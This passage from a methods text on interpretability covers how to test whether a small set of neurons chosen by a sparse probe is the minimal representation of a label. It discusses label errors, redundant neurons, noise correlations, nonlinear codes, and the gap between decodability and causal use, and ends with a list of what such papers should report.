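After establishing a plateau, a researcher can run the tests in this order. The label check comes before the correlations because wrong labels distort them.

1. Remove the selected neurons and train a new probe on the rest.
   - If accuracy falls to chance, this kind of probe can't extract the label from the remaining neurons alone. Next, drop each selected neuron separately from the full layer. If every drop takes accuracy below tolerance, and extra neurons never lower it, the selected set is the only minimal sufficient set for this probe and tolerance.
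   - If accuracy falls only part of the way, other neurons carry some of the information. The researcher can say that the selected neurons are unusually informative, but not that they are the whole representation.
   - If accuracy stays within tolerance, there are at least two sufficient sets, and the selected neurons are not the only minimal representation. The remaining steps look for the cause of the plateau.
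2. Ask people to check the labels of inputs that the full probe gets wrong. In layer D, nearly all of these labels are wrong. If many are, correct the labels throughout the dataset and plot the curve again. A curve that now flattens near 100% still has a ceiling.
3. Measure correlations separately within each class. If neurons form groups with correlations near 1, the layer contains near-copies, and the result is a choice of one neuron from each group.
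4. Weaken the signal and plot the curve again.
   - If accuracy now rises well past the old plateau size, the task was too easy. The neurons outside the selected set carry further information, and the old plateau size can't be used to measure the representation.
   - If the curve flattens at about the same size, well below 100%, the remaining neurons add little even without a ceiling. Moderate correlations throughout the layer then point to shared noise.

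Step 2 needs human judgement because disagreement with a probe doesn't prove that a label is wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors*, human checkers found that only 51% of the labels an algorithm had flagged were wrong.

### Where real layers depart from the model

Real layers often combine several causes. Suppose the 95 noise neurons in layer A each had a weak signal of 0.1. All 100 neurons together would be 97.9% accurate, and the five strong ones alone would be 96.3% accurate, which is within a tolerance of 2 points. Without the strong neurons, the other 95 would be 83.5% accurate, so they could not fully replace the strong ones but would still carry substantial signal. Wang and colleagues found a grammaticality signal in random neurons as well as selected ones, which is consistent with this case.

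Blicharz and Grunwald's study of AI-text detection is an example of redundancy. For each of six text generators, a sparse probe consistently selected 45 to 62 of 9,216 neurons. A probe restricted to these neurons was 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for a probe on all the neurons. Replacing the selected neurons' values with their averages left the full probe's accuracy largely intact. The full probe could then use only the remaining neurons' information, so the full set can't resemble layer A. The results don't show whether the remaining neurons are copies, share noise or carry their own evidence.

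Blicharz and Grunwald's further claim that the selected neurons are sufficient to drive the probe's classification is too strong. When they copied the neurons' values from AI-written texts into the activations for human texts, the classification changed for only 1.1% to 8.2% of texts. That was at least about ten times the rate for random neurons, but the other neurons usually outweighed the selected ones.

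Doimo and colleagues found noisy copies in wide image networks, called "clones" in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025). These clones are an intermediate case between layers B and D. They would pass the complement test even though no two of them are identical.

The answer can also change with the label. Kafashan and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they helped distinguish one pair of motion directions, and about 30% of the recorded neurons held 90% of the information about that pair. The same neurons held only about 55% of the information about a neighbouring pair. When they instead ranked neurons by average usefulness for all pairs, they needed about as many neurons as with a random order.

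The tests can miss a nonlinear code completely. Suppose one noise neuron in layer A has the value e, and another has e multiplied by the label. A linear probe can't use their product, so the complement test still gives 50%. The correlation between the two neurons is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, so it averages to zero over the classes. Computing the correlation for each class separately reveals the code.

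Noise correlations that affect accuracy are often too small to estimate reliably. If the neurons in layer D had correct labels, a weak signal of 0.2 and a noise correlation of 0.01, decoding from all 100 together would be 92.2% accurate, compared with 97.7% without the correlation. With 1,000 items, the error in estimating a single correlation is about 0.03, three times the correlation. The assumed form of the noise can also determine the conclusion. Moosavi and colleagues disagree with earlier studies over whether information in mouse visual cortex has a limit, and they attribute this to the earlier studies' simplified assumptions about how noise grows with the number of neurons.

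### None of these tests shows what the network uses

All the tests above use only recorded activations and labels, so they would give the same results for layer B whichever copies the network used. Blicharz and Grunwald's interventions have the same limitation, because they changed the input to a probe rather than the activations inside a running BERT.

A probe can rely on features that have little effect on the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a true-or-false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features from a sparse autoencoder. It ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features from both rankings changed up to 27% of the model's answers, while ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%,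 and ablating random features changed 1%.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models of nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth, the distance between brackets in the nested structure, and the identity of the most recent bracket still open. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the most recent open bracket ruined it. These interventions differ in kind, so their effects aren't directly comparable. The small effect of removing the depth and distance directions could also mean that the model has another copy of that information.

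### What a paper claiming a minimal set should report

- The layer and component that the neurons come from, the label, the inputs, and the tolerance with the reason for choosing it.
- Ranked, random and reversed curves with intervals, and the number of training items.
- The accuracy of a new probe after the selected neurons are gone, next to chance and the accuracy of the full layer.
- The result of dropping each selected neuron, and every other sufficient set that the search found. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting uncertainty about which explanation is right as well as the uncertainty in its score.
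- The same analysis on networks with random weights. Twenty such networks are enough for a significance test at the 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/21.
- For any claim about use, an intervention in the running network, with its replacement values and the original margin. Yavuz also recommends a control that takes replacement values from other inputs of the same kind, and a list of the sizes of all sufficient subsets.
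- Any definition or threshold that changed after the researchers saw the data. Yavuz lists such changes in an appendix. One of them, no longer counting exact ties as changed answers, reduced the number of questions with disjoint flipping subsets in one model from four to three.
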